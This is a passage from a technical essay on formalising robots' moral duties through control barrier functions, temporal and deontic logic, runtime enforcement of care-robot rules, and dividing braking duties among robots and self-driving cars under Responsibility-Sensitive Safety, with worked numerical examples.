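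Each constraint becomes a barrier function, and one quadratic program handles them all. An extra variable lets the robot violate the soft constraints for a penalty. The barriers that keep the robot away from people can use distance alone because the input in this system is joint speed; this would be a mistake if the input were acceleration. If the corridor robot could set its speed directly, then $\dot d = -u$ and $h = d - 0.5$ would be a valid barrier, with the limit $u \le d - 0.5$. This works as long as the motors reach the commanded speed almost at once, which is more plausible for a slow, light arm than for a loaded trolley.

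The program includes a worrying constraint that forbids the filter to change the proposed command by more than a fixed amount. This gives the task a hard constraint of its own, as binding as the one that protects the person. In the corridor at 1 m and 1 m/s, if the planner proposes +2 m/s², the filter must change the command by 3.5 m/s² to reach the limit of −1.5 m/s². If the program allows a change of at most 3 m/s², it has no solution.

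Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. With one of the arms, the share of time in which the robot satisfied every constraint ranged from 66% for washing someone in bed to 96% for feeding someone who was watching television. Without the constraints, the share was between 31% and 46%. These figures combine the two classes, so blocking the television counts the same as coming within 10 cm of a person. Judging whether the robot respects people's claims would require separate figures for each class.

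The system also has to find the right constraints. Even with perfect information about the room, it missed one in ten of the rules that human annotators had listed for bathing, and a filter cannot enforce missing rules. Spurious constraints can also stop the robot. An earlier system in the comparison often produced so many that no movement satisfied them all.

In a user study, participants fed by the robot with other people present rated it as safer and more appropriate with the constraints than without them. Each scenario had only five participants, aged 20 to 26, so the study provides little evidence about the older and disabled people such robots are meant for.

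The division into hard and soft does not match the division between claims and other considerations, as a list of constraints from both studies shows:

| Constraint | Study | Enforcement | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance to the person | Parma and colleagues | hard | a claim not to be struck |
| Tube around the planned path | Parma and colleagues | hard, except after an emergency stop | mainly nearby equipment, partly the operator's ability to predict the arm |
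| Limits on joint position, speed and acceleration | Parma and colleagues | hard | equipment |
| 10 cm from any person | Wu and colleagues | hard | a claim not to be struck or cut |
| 5 cm between the robot's links, joint limits | Wu and colleagues | hard | equipment |
| Low speed while feeding | Wu and colleagues | soft | arguably a claim |
| Clear view of the television | Wu and colleagues | soft | a preference |

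Several of the hard constraints only protect the machine. A joint limit that describes what the motor physically cannot do belongs to the input range $U$ and raises no moral question. But if exceeding the limit would only wear out a gearbox, the cost falls on the owner, and the robot should exceed it when doing so would avoid injuring someone. A program that treats both the gearbox limit and the constraint against injury as hard cannot give the person priority. The emergency stop of Parma and colleagues comes closer, since it drops the tube and keeps only the physical limits of the motors.

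Conversely, a speed limit near someone's mouth protects them from injury, yet the robot may exceed it by incurring a penalty. Engineers sometimes make such limits soft for another reason. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) recommends strict constraints for avoiding collisions and soft ones for limiting kinetic energy or power, because the exact upper limits on energy and power are hard to define. But uncertainty about how hard a blow must be to injure someone is a reason to set the limit low, and it doesn't weaken the person's claim to protection. A designer who softens the limit for this reason lets the task outweigh that claim.

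All the constraints in E²-CARE must hold throughout a movement. Wu and colleagues want to add rules containing "eventually" and "until", because a robot could satisfy all the current constraints without ever bringing the next spoonful.

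## Duties with deadlines, exceptions and repair after a breach

Suppose a patient in the care home has a right that the delivery robot bring their medicine within ten minutes. The robot sets out from the pharmacy, so it starts outside the set of states in which the medicine has arrived, and a controller that kept it there would fail the patient completely. The robot has to reach a set by a deadline and respect everyone else's claims on the way. Control engineers call this a *reach-avoid* problem. With a target set $G$, the moral set $M$ and a deadline $T$, the robot can succeed from a state if

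$$\text{for some admissible } u(\cdot) \text{ and some } \tau \le T:\quad x(\tau) \in G \;\text{ and }\; x(t) \in M \text{ for all } t \le \tau.$$

If we accept every state that passes separate tests for the deadline and the distance requirement, we accept too many. Suppose the robot drives at up to 1 m/s and is 60 m from the patient's door with 100 seconds left, and somebody is standing in a narrow part of the corridor and doesn't move. The robot could reach the door in time by squeezing past at 0.2 m, or stay half a metre from the person indefinitely by waiting, so the state passes both tests even though the robot can't do both.

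Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can handle the combined problem if the engineer changes the score. Let $g$ be non-negative exactly on the target set. A trajectory then scores

$$\max_{\tau \le T}\; \min\Big( g(x(\tau)),\; \min_{t \le \tau} c(x(t)) \Big),$$

which is non-negative only if the robot arrives in time without a breach before it arrives.

### A deadline as a shrinking set

A deadline can become an invariance condition again if the permitted set changes with time. Let $r$ be the distance in metres still to drive, and suppose the robot sets its speed $u$ directly, up to 1 m/s. After $t$ seconds it can arrive on time only if $r$ is at most $600 - t$. So let

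$$b(t, r) = 600 - t - r, \qquad C(t) = \{r : b(t,r) \ge 0\}.$$

The set includes all positions within 600 m of the door at the start, within 300 m after five minutes, and within 60 m after nine. At ten minutes it includes only the door, so a robot that never leaves the set has delivered the medicine.

*Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) sets out the theory for such moving sets. The barrier condition gains a term for the movement of the set:

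$$\max_{u \in U}\; \frac{\partial b}{\partial t} + \nabla b \cdot f \;\ge\; -\alpha(b).$$

For the delivery, the deadline uses up one metre of margin per second and driving earns back $u$. With $\alpha(b) = 0.01\,b$ the condition becomes

$$u \ge 1 - 0.01\,b.$$

The robot may stand still with 100 m or more to spare, but it must drive at half speed with 50 m to spare and at full speed with nothing to spare. If it starts 300 m from the door, it may wait 200 seconds, set off slowly, and arrive about two seconds before the deadline. If the patient's only right is to have the medicine within ten minutes, this delay does not violate it. But a patient in pain would benefit from every minute saved. To make the robot arrive earlier, the designer needs a goal as well as a constraint.

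The duty can become impossible to fulfil long before the deadline. If the robot still has 150 m to go after eight minutes, $b = -30$ and the medicine will be at least half a minute late whatever the robot does. Similarly, the overfished stock's fall below its floor was already unavoidable four years before it happened.

A designer can also specify a set that shrinks too fast for the machine to stay inside. In the 2025 theory, a *candidate* barrier needs only some continuous path that stays in the moving set, while a *valid* one must satisfy the barrier condition under the machine's own dynamics. A set that shrinks from 600 m to nothing in 200 seconds gives a candidate barrier, because a path could move at 3 m/s, but the barrier is not valid for a robot that drives at 1 m/s.

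### Writing duties as formulas

Engineers who have many timed duties usually write them in a temporal logic and derive the barriers from the formulas. The most common for this purpose is *signal temporal logic*, which Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, describe as a formalism for constraints on time and space. The medicine and the half metre together are

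$$\text{eventually}_{[0,600]}\,(r = 0) \;\wedge\; \text{always}_{[0,600]}\,(d \ge 0.5).$$

The older *linear temporal logic* has "always" and "eventually" but no clock, so it can require the robot to deliver the medicine at some point but cannot directly specify when. Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use it to give a robot, such as a Mars rover, the task "always safe, and also this goal", where "safe" means being in the set that a barrier function defines. Invariance is then one formula among many. They assume that the two halves do not conflict and that some policy has a chance of satisfying both. That assumption is false in the blocked corridor, and the formula does not show this.

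In these logics, the choice of operator can change what a promise requires. Take the robot's promise "I will wait until you have gone by". In the standard definition, which Cai and Vasile use, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens. If the promise is written with "until" and the person stops in the corridor and never goes by, the robot has broken its promise even though it waited. The operator "release" avoids this, because it lets the robot wait forever and forbids it only to move before the person has passed.

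*Fixed-Time Convergent Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems Under STL Tasks* (2021) builds one barrier for each "always" or "eventually" and its time interval, and then combines them. The smallest of several margins has kinks, so the construction uses a smooth function that is never larger than the minimum, usually

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln \sum_j e^{-\eta\, h_j}.$$

With $\eta = 10$ and ten duties that each have 0.2 m to spare, the combined margin is −0.03 m. The robot would count as in breach even though it keeps every duty. The method therefore switches each barrier off when its interval ends, which leaves fewer duties to combine.

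Switching off the barrier at the ten-minute deadline is sensible if the robot has delivered the medicine. If the medicine is late, however, this removes the only constraint that made the robot go to the patient. At minute eleven it may drive back to the pharmacy with the medicine on board.

An autonomous system can also learn to pursue a positive duty. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* defines an obligation, such as rescuing someone from the water, as a set of action sequences and trains a neural network to choose the next step. It treats duties to respect a constraint separately. The trained network proposes a step in every state, including states from which the rescue will come too late, so someone still has to identify those states.

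### What is owed after a breach

The barrier condition also applies outside the permitted set, provided the designer defines $\alpha$ for negative numbers. Suppose the robot can reverse and has come within 0.3 m of the person. With $h = d - 0.5$, the shortfall is 0.2 m. The inequality from the previous section holds whatever the sign of $h(0)$, so with $\alpha(h) = h$

$$h(t) \ge -0.2\,e^{-t}.$$

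After one second the shortfall is at most 0.07 m, and after three seconds at most 0.01 m. If the robot sets its speed directly, the condition requires it to back away at 0.2 m/s at first and more slowly as it nears the line. A robot that moves only as fast as the condition requires never reaches the line. The designer can instead use $\alpha(h) = -\sqrt{|h|}$ outside the set, which forces the robot back within 0.9 seconds. Barriers of this kind can also drive a system into a target set. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2021) notes that they give an upper bound on the arrival time, whereas a time-varying barrier lets the designer shape the set at every moment.

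A barrier can require a robot to stop wronging somebody. It does not require anything further, because a robot back at half a metre is in the same state as one that never came closer. If the person is owed an apology or compensation, the state has to record the debt. A variable $z$ could add up the shortfall in distance over time. A robot that backs away at the minimum rate accumulates at most 0.2 metre-seconds, and the designer can require that some act of repair bring $z$ back to zero within a minute. A message on the robot's screen would formally satisfy this requirement. Whether it amounts to an apology depends on whether the person takes it as one and whether the operator, who was probably at fault, endorses it.

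The person in the corridor had a claim to the half metre and, only if that failed, a claim to repair. A rule that permits every state in which the robot has either kept its distance or made amends treats the two as interchangeable. This is the liability rule that Nozick considered for some boundaries. Under it, a robot in a hurry could crowd people all day and pay each of them, since each payment would return it to the permitted set.

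Logicians call the second duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. The example in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is a medicine cabinet. An agent ought to ensure that it is full. If it isn't, the agent ought to ensure that an order goes out next:

$$\text{ought}(A) \,\wedge\, \neg A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{ought}(\text{next } B).$$

The first duty is still there on the left-hand side, so placing orders does not make an empty cabinet acceptable.

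We cannot express a duty to repair a breach by reading "ought" as "always". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, repeat an old argument against this reading. If something is always true, it is true now, so an obligation that meant "always" could never be broken. A breach would mean "always $A$, and not $A$", which is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything. A robot that had come too close would then be just as obliged to keep driving as to apologise.

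An engineer can read "always $d \ge 0.5$" as a description of the runs the controller should produce, with the obligation lying in the instruction to produce them. If a run breaks the formula, the controller has failed and no absurdity follows. This reading seems right, but the formula then gives no guidance about the rest of the run. Once the robot has come within half a metre, the formula is false whether the robot backs away or drives on.

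### Rules with exceptions

People who write duties for care robots tend to write sentences with "unless" in them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a system, SLEEC@run.time, that enforces such sentences while a robot works. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their robot helps patients with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre, under nine rules. This is the one for a patient who should be eating:

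| | Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| If | the patient is not yet ready | remind them to eat |
| Unless | they are asleep | wake them gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert a nurse |
| Unless | they are in REM sleep | let them sleep and inform a nurse |
| Unless | they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) | alert a nurse |

The second line contains a deadline and a contrary-to-duty obligation, since the nurse comes in only if the robot has failed to wake the patient. Elsewhere "after" can delay a duty, as when the robot gives the patient a minute's rest before showing the next exercise.

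Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones, but in the formal version each exception counts only if all the conditions above it also hold. A patient who is awake, not ready to eat and at risk of hypoglycaemia fails the second condition, so the robot stops at the first line and reminds them to eat. It doesn't alert the nurse, which is presumably not what anyone wants. De Sanctis and colleagues defend the ordering in their exercise rule as a proportionate response, and leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming. In the mealtime rule, the ordering looks like a mistake that is hard to see from the table.

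It also matters which action is the default and which is the exception. The rule on medical data requires the robot to share a patient's data with a person who asks, unless the patient has not consented or the person is not authorised. If the robot fails to register that consent is missing, it shares the data. A rule requiring the robot to withhold data unless the patient has consented would be safer, because the robot would then withhold the data whenever it had not registered consent.

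### Three regions and a kernel

De Sanctis and colleagues divide the ethically relevant states into three regions. In the *ethics-respectful* region, no rule is triggered. In the *ethics-critical* region, at least one rule is triggered and the robot's behaviour may be unacceptable, but a sequence of corrective actions can return it to the ethics-respectful region. In the *ethics-disregarding* region, the behaviour is unacceptable and no such sequence exists. A system can enter this region because it has no rules, because its rules are incomplete, or because it does not follow them. The system is *ethics enforceable* if, after any change of state, fulfilling some set of obligations would return it to the ethics-respectful region.

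This resembles viability but divides the states differently. Take the rule "if the gap is below half a metre, back away until it isn't":

| State of the corridor robot | In the permitted set | In the kernel | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m away at 1 m/s | yes | yes | respectful |
| 1 m away at 2 m/s | yes | no | respectful |
| 0.3 m away at rest, able to reverse | no | no | critical |
| 0.3 m away at rest, unable to reverse | no | no | disregarding |

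The respectful region corresponds to the permitted set, not to the kernel. At 1 m and 2 m/s the robot has not yet triggered a rule, and if it cannot reverse, it passes directly from the respectful region to the disregarding one. The kernel concerns avoiding a breach, but enforceability concerns recovering from one, so a robot that repeatedly crowds people and backs off could be ethics enforceable even though no controlled invariant set inside the permitted set would contain its path.

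The kernel's complement groups the last three rows together, but the regions separate a breach the robot can end from one it cannot. That difference matters a great deal to the person affected. Kittel and colleagues drew a similar distinction between ecosystems that can recover and those that cannot.

The critical region also contains states in which nobody has done anything wrong. When a patient is ready to exercise, the robot should greet them, and the system counts as "critical" until the robot does so. This is reasonable for a positive duty, because the duty has come due. The label fits less well when the obligation is to do nothing. If a tired patient complains but has asked to exercise in silence, the robot must not encourage them. Doing nothing changes none of the conditions, so by definition the system stays critical until the patient stops complaining.

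### The loop and its test

The enforcer monitors, analyses, plans and executes in a loop, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. The monitor turns sensor readings into yes-or-no conditions, so that a room at 26 °C or more counts as too warm. The enforcer passes these conditions to a formal model of the rules, which returns the obligations now in force. An executor translates the obligations into tasks that take precedence over whatever the robot had planned. The enforcer can therefore add actions such as a greeting or a call to a nurse, which a safety filter cannot do.

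De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random conditions. The system issued the expected obligations in all of them, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. They also ran synthetic rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, and the rule model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Real rule sets are far smaller, and the rule model alone took under two milliseconds on their own nine rules.

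The delay is negligible for waking a patient, but a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 15 cm in that time, so the loop is unsuitable for braking. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expected answers came from the same formal meaning of "unless" that the system uses. A reminder would therefore pass as correct in a test where the awake patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia. The tests also simulated the robot's sensing and actions, and checked only which tasks the system issued. The paper concludes that these tasks brought people back to an acceptable situation, but the tests did not check this. The team demonstrated only one rule on a real humanoid robot, and that prototype does not yet implement the time limits. Four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the rule set, but no patients or nurses did.

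In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) object to fixing such rules in advance. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between *hard ethics*, the limits that law and safety impose, and *soft ethics*, the choices left open within them. For a drone that monitors wildlife, airspace rules are hard, while the balance between good data, undisturbed animals and the neighbours' privacy is soft and may change with the season. They propose that designers specify how a system learns and revises people's preferences, but leave the preferences themselves until it is running. SLEEC@run.time partly does this, since it can load new rules while the robot works, but somebody still has to think of a preference before it can become a rule. For claims that is an advantage, because the person in the corridor should not have to renegotiate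 their half metre with every robot that comes past.

### Obligations in deontic logic

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose a different starting point, *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. They object that control engineering hides ethics in costs and constraints. They argue that these are hard to choose, and that generally nobody can give a high-level account of what a choice entails. For example, an engineer who lowers a weight or allows more slack generally can't say how the car's behaviour will change in kind.

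In the corridor, the complaint is fair for some encodings but not for others. It applies to the penalty strength $\eta$ of Batzorig and colleagues, because how well a given value protects the person depends on what the planner proposes. The soft constraints of the feeding robot have the same problem. But the meaning of $d \ge 0.5$ is obvious, and even the gain $\gamma$ has a clear meaning, at least when the barrier follows the kernel: a higher gain lets the robot brake later but never lets it come closer. The joint effect of hard constraints can be obscure. Few people would guess that a floor of 50 tonnes and a harvest of 10 together require a stock of 60.

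The logic they use is the philosopher John Horty's *dominance act utilitarianism*. It represents possible futures as a tree and gives each future a value. An action leaves some futures open and closes others. An action is optimal if no other available action is better whatever the other agents do. An agent ought to see to it that $A$ if every optimal action guarantees $A$.

The corridor example at 1.5 m and 2 m/s can be written in this form with invented values. Braking keeps the gap but delivers slightly late, which is worth 10. Coasting breaches the claim but delivers on time, which is worth 12 minus a penalty $p$ for the breach. If $p = 3$, braking is optimal and the robot ought to keep the gap, but if $p = 1$, coasting is optimal and, under this logic, the robot ought to breach the claim. The weight now has a high-level meaning, because the obligation changes at $p = 2$ and a program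 can find that threshold. But the obligation still depends on the numbers the designer chooses. An agent that always acts optimally always meets its obligations in this logic, so a designer who chose $p = 1$ has built a robot that reliably fulfils a bad obligation.

For that reason, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check whether a system has the obligations its designer intended, which is a separate question from whether it meets them. They applied their program to a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. In nearly every state, the car lacked the obligation never to collide, because another driver could always hit it. They then added a second car that crashes only if it is aggressive and the first car refuses to yield. The first car now had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step, as long as yielding had a high enough weight. With different weights, that obligation disappeared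 and the first car was permitted to drive aggressively.

They also translated some of the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division for how self-driving cars should behave. One rule is that right of way is given, not taken. They expressed it as a rule that a car must not proceed unless it has been given way. This replaced the more obvious formula, which obliges a car either not to proceed or to have been given way by everyone. A car sliding on a wet road can't help proceeding, so that formula would oblige it to make everyone else give way.

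The proposal also makes a car responsible only for accidents it is involved in. In the logic, a car counts as bringing about a crash between two others if it could refrain from helping to cause the crash and deliberately does not. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that the proposal permits cars to facilitate accidents. In the corridor, the designer had to restate the duty so that it separated what the robot does from what happens near it, whereas the logic has an operator for that distinction.

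It works less well when a breach is unavoidable. If a collision is inevitable, the obligation to prevent it lapses, because no action can guarantee that it will be avoided. At 1 m and 2 m/s, the robot would no longer be obliged to keep the gap. This is reasonable as advice about what to do next, but the person still has a claim, and it is about to be breached.

Obligations can also lapse because the agent behaved badly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that an obligation to do something eventually does not always persist to the next moment, even if the agent has not yet fulfilled it and still can. It persists if the agent has acted optimally and could not have fulfilled it already, but after a poor choice some other action may have become the best one. A robot that delays bringing medicine might therefore no longer be obliged to bring it. The shrinking set avoids this problem because the distance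 it permits depends only on the time.

### Extending the logic to learned behaviour

The 2024 paper extends the logic to systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward. *Expected act utilitarianism* ranks actions by their expected value. A *strategic* obligation is something the agent guarantees by following its optimal policy forever. Obligations in the original logic applied only to the next action. To check a strategic obligation, the program computes the optimal policy, removes all actions outside it and tests whether the guarantee holds in what remains. On a model of a pole balancing on a cart, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, a check took 21 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor.

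Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move goes in the chosen direction only 70% of the time. The shortest route risks contaminating a playground, so the drone should avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. They adjusted the policy step by step to increase the expected reward, except when the probability of avoiding the playground was too low, in which case they adjusted it to raise that probability. The expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120, while the probability fluctuated around 0.75.

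The adjustment changes the policy but not the reward, and in the logic obligations come from the reward. The drone now avoids the playground, but according to the logic it still ought to take the direct route. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) present a related method that finds a local maximum of the mission's value, subject to a constraint in deontic logic. They describe this as maximising two value functions at once, one of them implicit in the obligation. So this line of work has also arrived at constraints, though ones that a person can read.

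In another experiment, agents in random grid worlds learned behind a "shield" that blocked every forbidden move. Those that learned only from reward had, on average, a probability below 0.2 of meeting the obligation without the shield. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a forbidden move has no reason to learn to avoid it, and the same presumably holds for a planner trained behind a barrier filter.

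The paper also tests a contrary-to-duty obligation. The drone ought to reach a checkpoint at its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind blows it north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone north and confirmed that it then had the second obligation. It has that obligation because going back is the best way to collect the reward. The drone does not owe the return to anyone, and if it had flown over the playground, it would owe the parents an explanation only if the designer had given explanations a value.

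On the medicine round, each formalism supplies something the other lacks. The barrier gives the speed the robot must maintain when it has 50 m to spare, and how it must back away if it gets too close to someone. The logic does not include such numbers, because Shea-Blymyer and Abbas deliberately leave the physics to a lower-level controller. If the robot is still in the corridor when the ten minutes are up, the shrinking set is empty and no speed can return the robot to it. The logic can still express that the robot ought to have arrived, that it did not, and that it ought now to alert a nurse. That alert can have its own deadline, and so a new shrinking set.

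## Dividing a duty among several agents

On its way to the patient, the delivery robot meets a cleaning robot coming the other way. The delivery robot is moving at 1.6 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s². The cleaner is moving at 0.8 m/s and can brake at up to 1 m/s². They are 1.7 m apart in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, and they must stay at least half a metre from each other. That condition doesn't determine which of them has to brake. If each waits for the other to brake, they collide, and neither operator has broken a duty that was clearly theirs.

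The barrier condition for a single robot extends to the pair. Together the robots can reduce their closing speed by 3 m/s every second, so their margin is

$$h = d - 0.5 - \frac{(v_1 + v_2)^2}{2 \cdot 3} = 0.24 \text{ m}.$$

The formula is exact here because, with the brakes fully on, both robots stop after 0.8 seconds. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the rates at which they brake and the designer chooses $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the condition becomes

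$$a_1 + a_2 \;\ge\; 3\left(1 - \frac{2h}{v_1 + v_2}\right) = 2.4 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

To turn this into individual duties, the designer picks two weights that are not negative and add up to one:

$$a_1 \ge 2.4\,w_1, \qquad a_2 \ge 2.4\,w_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The two inequalities add up to the joint condition, so if each robot does its share, the pair keeps its distance. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, prove this for any number of agents, even if the weights change over time. The proof holds for every choice of weights, so the designer cannot use it to decide which choice is fair. Once the designer has chosen the weights, each operator has a definite duty, and the other has a claim that they fulfil it.

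### What the weights mean

| Rule | Delivery robot brakes at | Cleaner brakes at | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.2 | 1.2 | no, the cleaner can manage only 1 |
| Shares by ability | 1.6 | 0.8 | yes |
| Everything on the delivery robot | 2.4 | 0 | no |
| Everything on the cleaner | 0 | 2.4 | no |

Equal shares require the cleaner to brake harder than it can, although they seem fair because they favour nobody. If the cleaner brakes as hard as it can and the delivery robot keeps to 1.2 m/s², they stop only 0.31 m apart. Shares by ability require each robot to use 80 per cent of its braking power, so they are also equal in a sense. However, an operator who fits worse brakes gets a smaller duty, and everyone else has to make up the difference. A rule of this kind therefore also needs a duty to have adequate brakes.

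Other rules divide the duty by conduct or status. If the cleaner rolled out of a side door without checking, many people would say that it should do the stopping. If the delivery robot is carrying urgent medicine, it may have priority, which is another reason for the cleaner to stop. But the cleaner cannot supply more than 1 m/s², so the delivery robot must supply at least 1.4 m/s² even if it is blameless. Any share for the delivery robot between 1.4 and 2 m/s² works, so fault or priority can only determine its share within that range. The operator at fault can still pay for the delay afterwards. To apply a rule based on fault, the designer also has to record in the state which robot came out of the door.

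The weights divide permitted acceleration as well as required braking. At a gap of 2.9 m and the same speeds, the right-hand side of the joint condition is −0.6, so the robots' accelerations may total up to 0.6 m/s². If the shares are set by ability, the delivery robot may accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s² and the cleaner at up to 0.2 m/s². This is awkward for a priority rule, because the robot that must give way when space is short gets most of the permitted acceleration when there is plenty of space.

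Agents can also divide the changes to their plans instead of the total braking. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) measures an agent's responsibility by how far it is willing to depart from what it wanted to do. Suppose the delivery robot was already going to brake at 1.4 m/s² to turn into a room, while the cleaner was going to coast, and together they need another 1 m/s² of braking. If each adds half, the delivery robot brakes at 1.9 m/s² and the cleaner at 0.5. The delivery robot does nearly four fifths of the braking, though both depart equally from their plans.

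With more robots, a fixed rule works badly because each robot has a share in several pairs at once. Sah and Keshavan choose the weights so that the agent with the least to spare has as much to spare as possible. In the corridor this gives shares of 1.7 and 0.7, which leave each robot 0.3 m/s² in reserve. They simulated groups of 6 to 12 vehicles with crossing paths, 160 tasks for identical vehicles and 160 for vehicles of differing strength. This is how the groups of differing strength fared:

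| Rule for the weights | Steps at which some vehicle could not do its share | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| By ability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Optimised | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

Dividing the duty by ability worked hardly better than dividing it equally, because ability measures how strong a vehicle is but not how many others it has to avoid at the same time. The optimised shares account for that number, but a central computer has to recalculate them from every vehicle's position at every step. Operators therefore cannot know in advance how much of the duty their vehicle will bear, which is tolerable inside one company's warehouse but much less so between strangers on a road.

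### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Strangers on a road need to know their shares of a duty beforehand. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye proposal that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas analysed in deontic logic, is the best-known attempt to define those shares. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) observe that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, so they aim for a car that never causes one. They base its duties on the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires reasonable care in activities that could harm others.

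For two cars in one lane, the duty falls almost entirely on the car behind. It must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst that the rules allow. The front car brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking anyone may expect of it, while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ until it responds and then brakes at $b_r$, the least it must manage.

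Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s and the response time is half a second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it responds and another 55.1 m while it brakes. The front car covers 25 m, so the safe distance is 40.4 m.

The result depends heavily on $b_f$. If the rear car may assume that the front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s², 25.4 m is enough. If it must treat the front car as able to stop instantly, it needs 65.4 m, and traffic hardly flows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these numbers, because they determine what road users may assume about one another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add that the line between assertive and aggressive driving in RSS depends on what a particular society accepts.

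When the distance becomes unsafe, each car must carry out a *proper response*. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$. After that, it must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until then. The front car must not brake harder than $b_f$.

The proof that nobody then hits the car in front is by induction over time. When a safe distance first becomes unsafe, the gap is just large enough for the manoeuvre in the formula, so a rear car that responds properly cannot hit the front car before the distance becomes safe again or the rear car stops. A stopped rear car moves off only once the distance is safe. Either way, the pair is back at a safe distance, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. The argument holds for every pair, provided that no car reverses,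 so there are no rear-end collisions if everyone complies.

A car can deal with each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, because every limit requires it to hold back. The paper shows that this could fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind. A car between a braking car ahead and a speeding one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once.

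The shares differ in other situations. If two cars meet head-on in a lane, both must brake, but the one going the wrong way must brake harder. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways, and the other need only avoid moving sideways itself. At a junction, cars on the priority route may drive normally, but they must still brake for anyone already stuck in their way if they have room.

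To assign blame after a crash, an investigator finds the moment from which the situation was continuously dangerous and checks whether each car made the proper response from then on. Any car that did not is responsible, and both cars can be. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when an approaching car can no longer stop, the driver is not responsible.

Under RSS, a car that has done its share must still avoid a crash caused by another car's failure to respond properly, if it can do so without causing another crash. The weights in the corridor example don't include this rule. Suppose the cleaner brakes at 0.6 m/s² instead of its share of 0.8. If the delivery robot keeps to its own share of 1.6, they stop 0.37 m apart. If it brakes fully, they stop 0.53 m apart and nobody is wronged. Most people would think that the delivery robot ought to brake fully and that the cleaner's operator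 is still at fault, which is roughly what RSS concludes.

RSS also derives a distance for a pedestrian standing on a residential street. If she takes half a second to respond and can accelerate and brake at up to 2 m/s², she could move 0.5 m before stopping, so cars must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. The radius equals the corridor's half metre, but it measures how far she might move, not how much space she can demand.

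### Criticism and revision

RSS judges drivers by assumptions that can fail even when no one drives badly. If the front car hits a fallen tree, it decelerates at much more than 8 m/s², and a car following 40.4 m behind hits it. Read literally, the definition puts the blame on the front car because it slowed down too quickly. A court would probably ask whether the front car's driver could have seen the tree.

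In *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) criticise RSS and similar schemes for rigidly assuming that everyone follows a prescribed response in an emergency, and for paying little attention to context, such as fog, ice or a blocked lane that forces cars briefly onto the wrong side of the road. They show that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can express RSS as the special case in which each car has only one possible action, a fixed deceleration. An engineer can then loosen this assumption. In their example of a car merging onto a motorway, they limit how sharply the car already in the lane may steer and accelerate, since it has less of a duty to make room. The merging car keeps its full ability to manoeuvre but gets a lower top speed. These limits considerably change the set of unsafe states, which now reflects the merging car's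 duty to leave enough space.

Other researchers have kept the scheme and checked or extended it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to verify the rules for driving in a single direction, and translates the verified model into code that can be tested in simulation. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the scheme's logical foundations, refers to versions that allow for swerving and perception errors, and to work that fits the parameters to recorded driving.

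### Duties that depend on what an agent is

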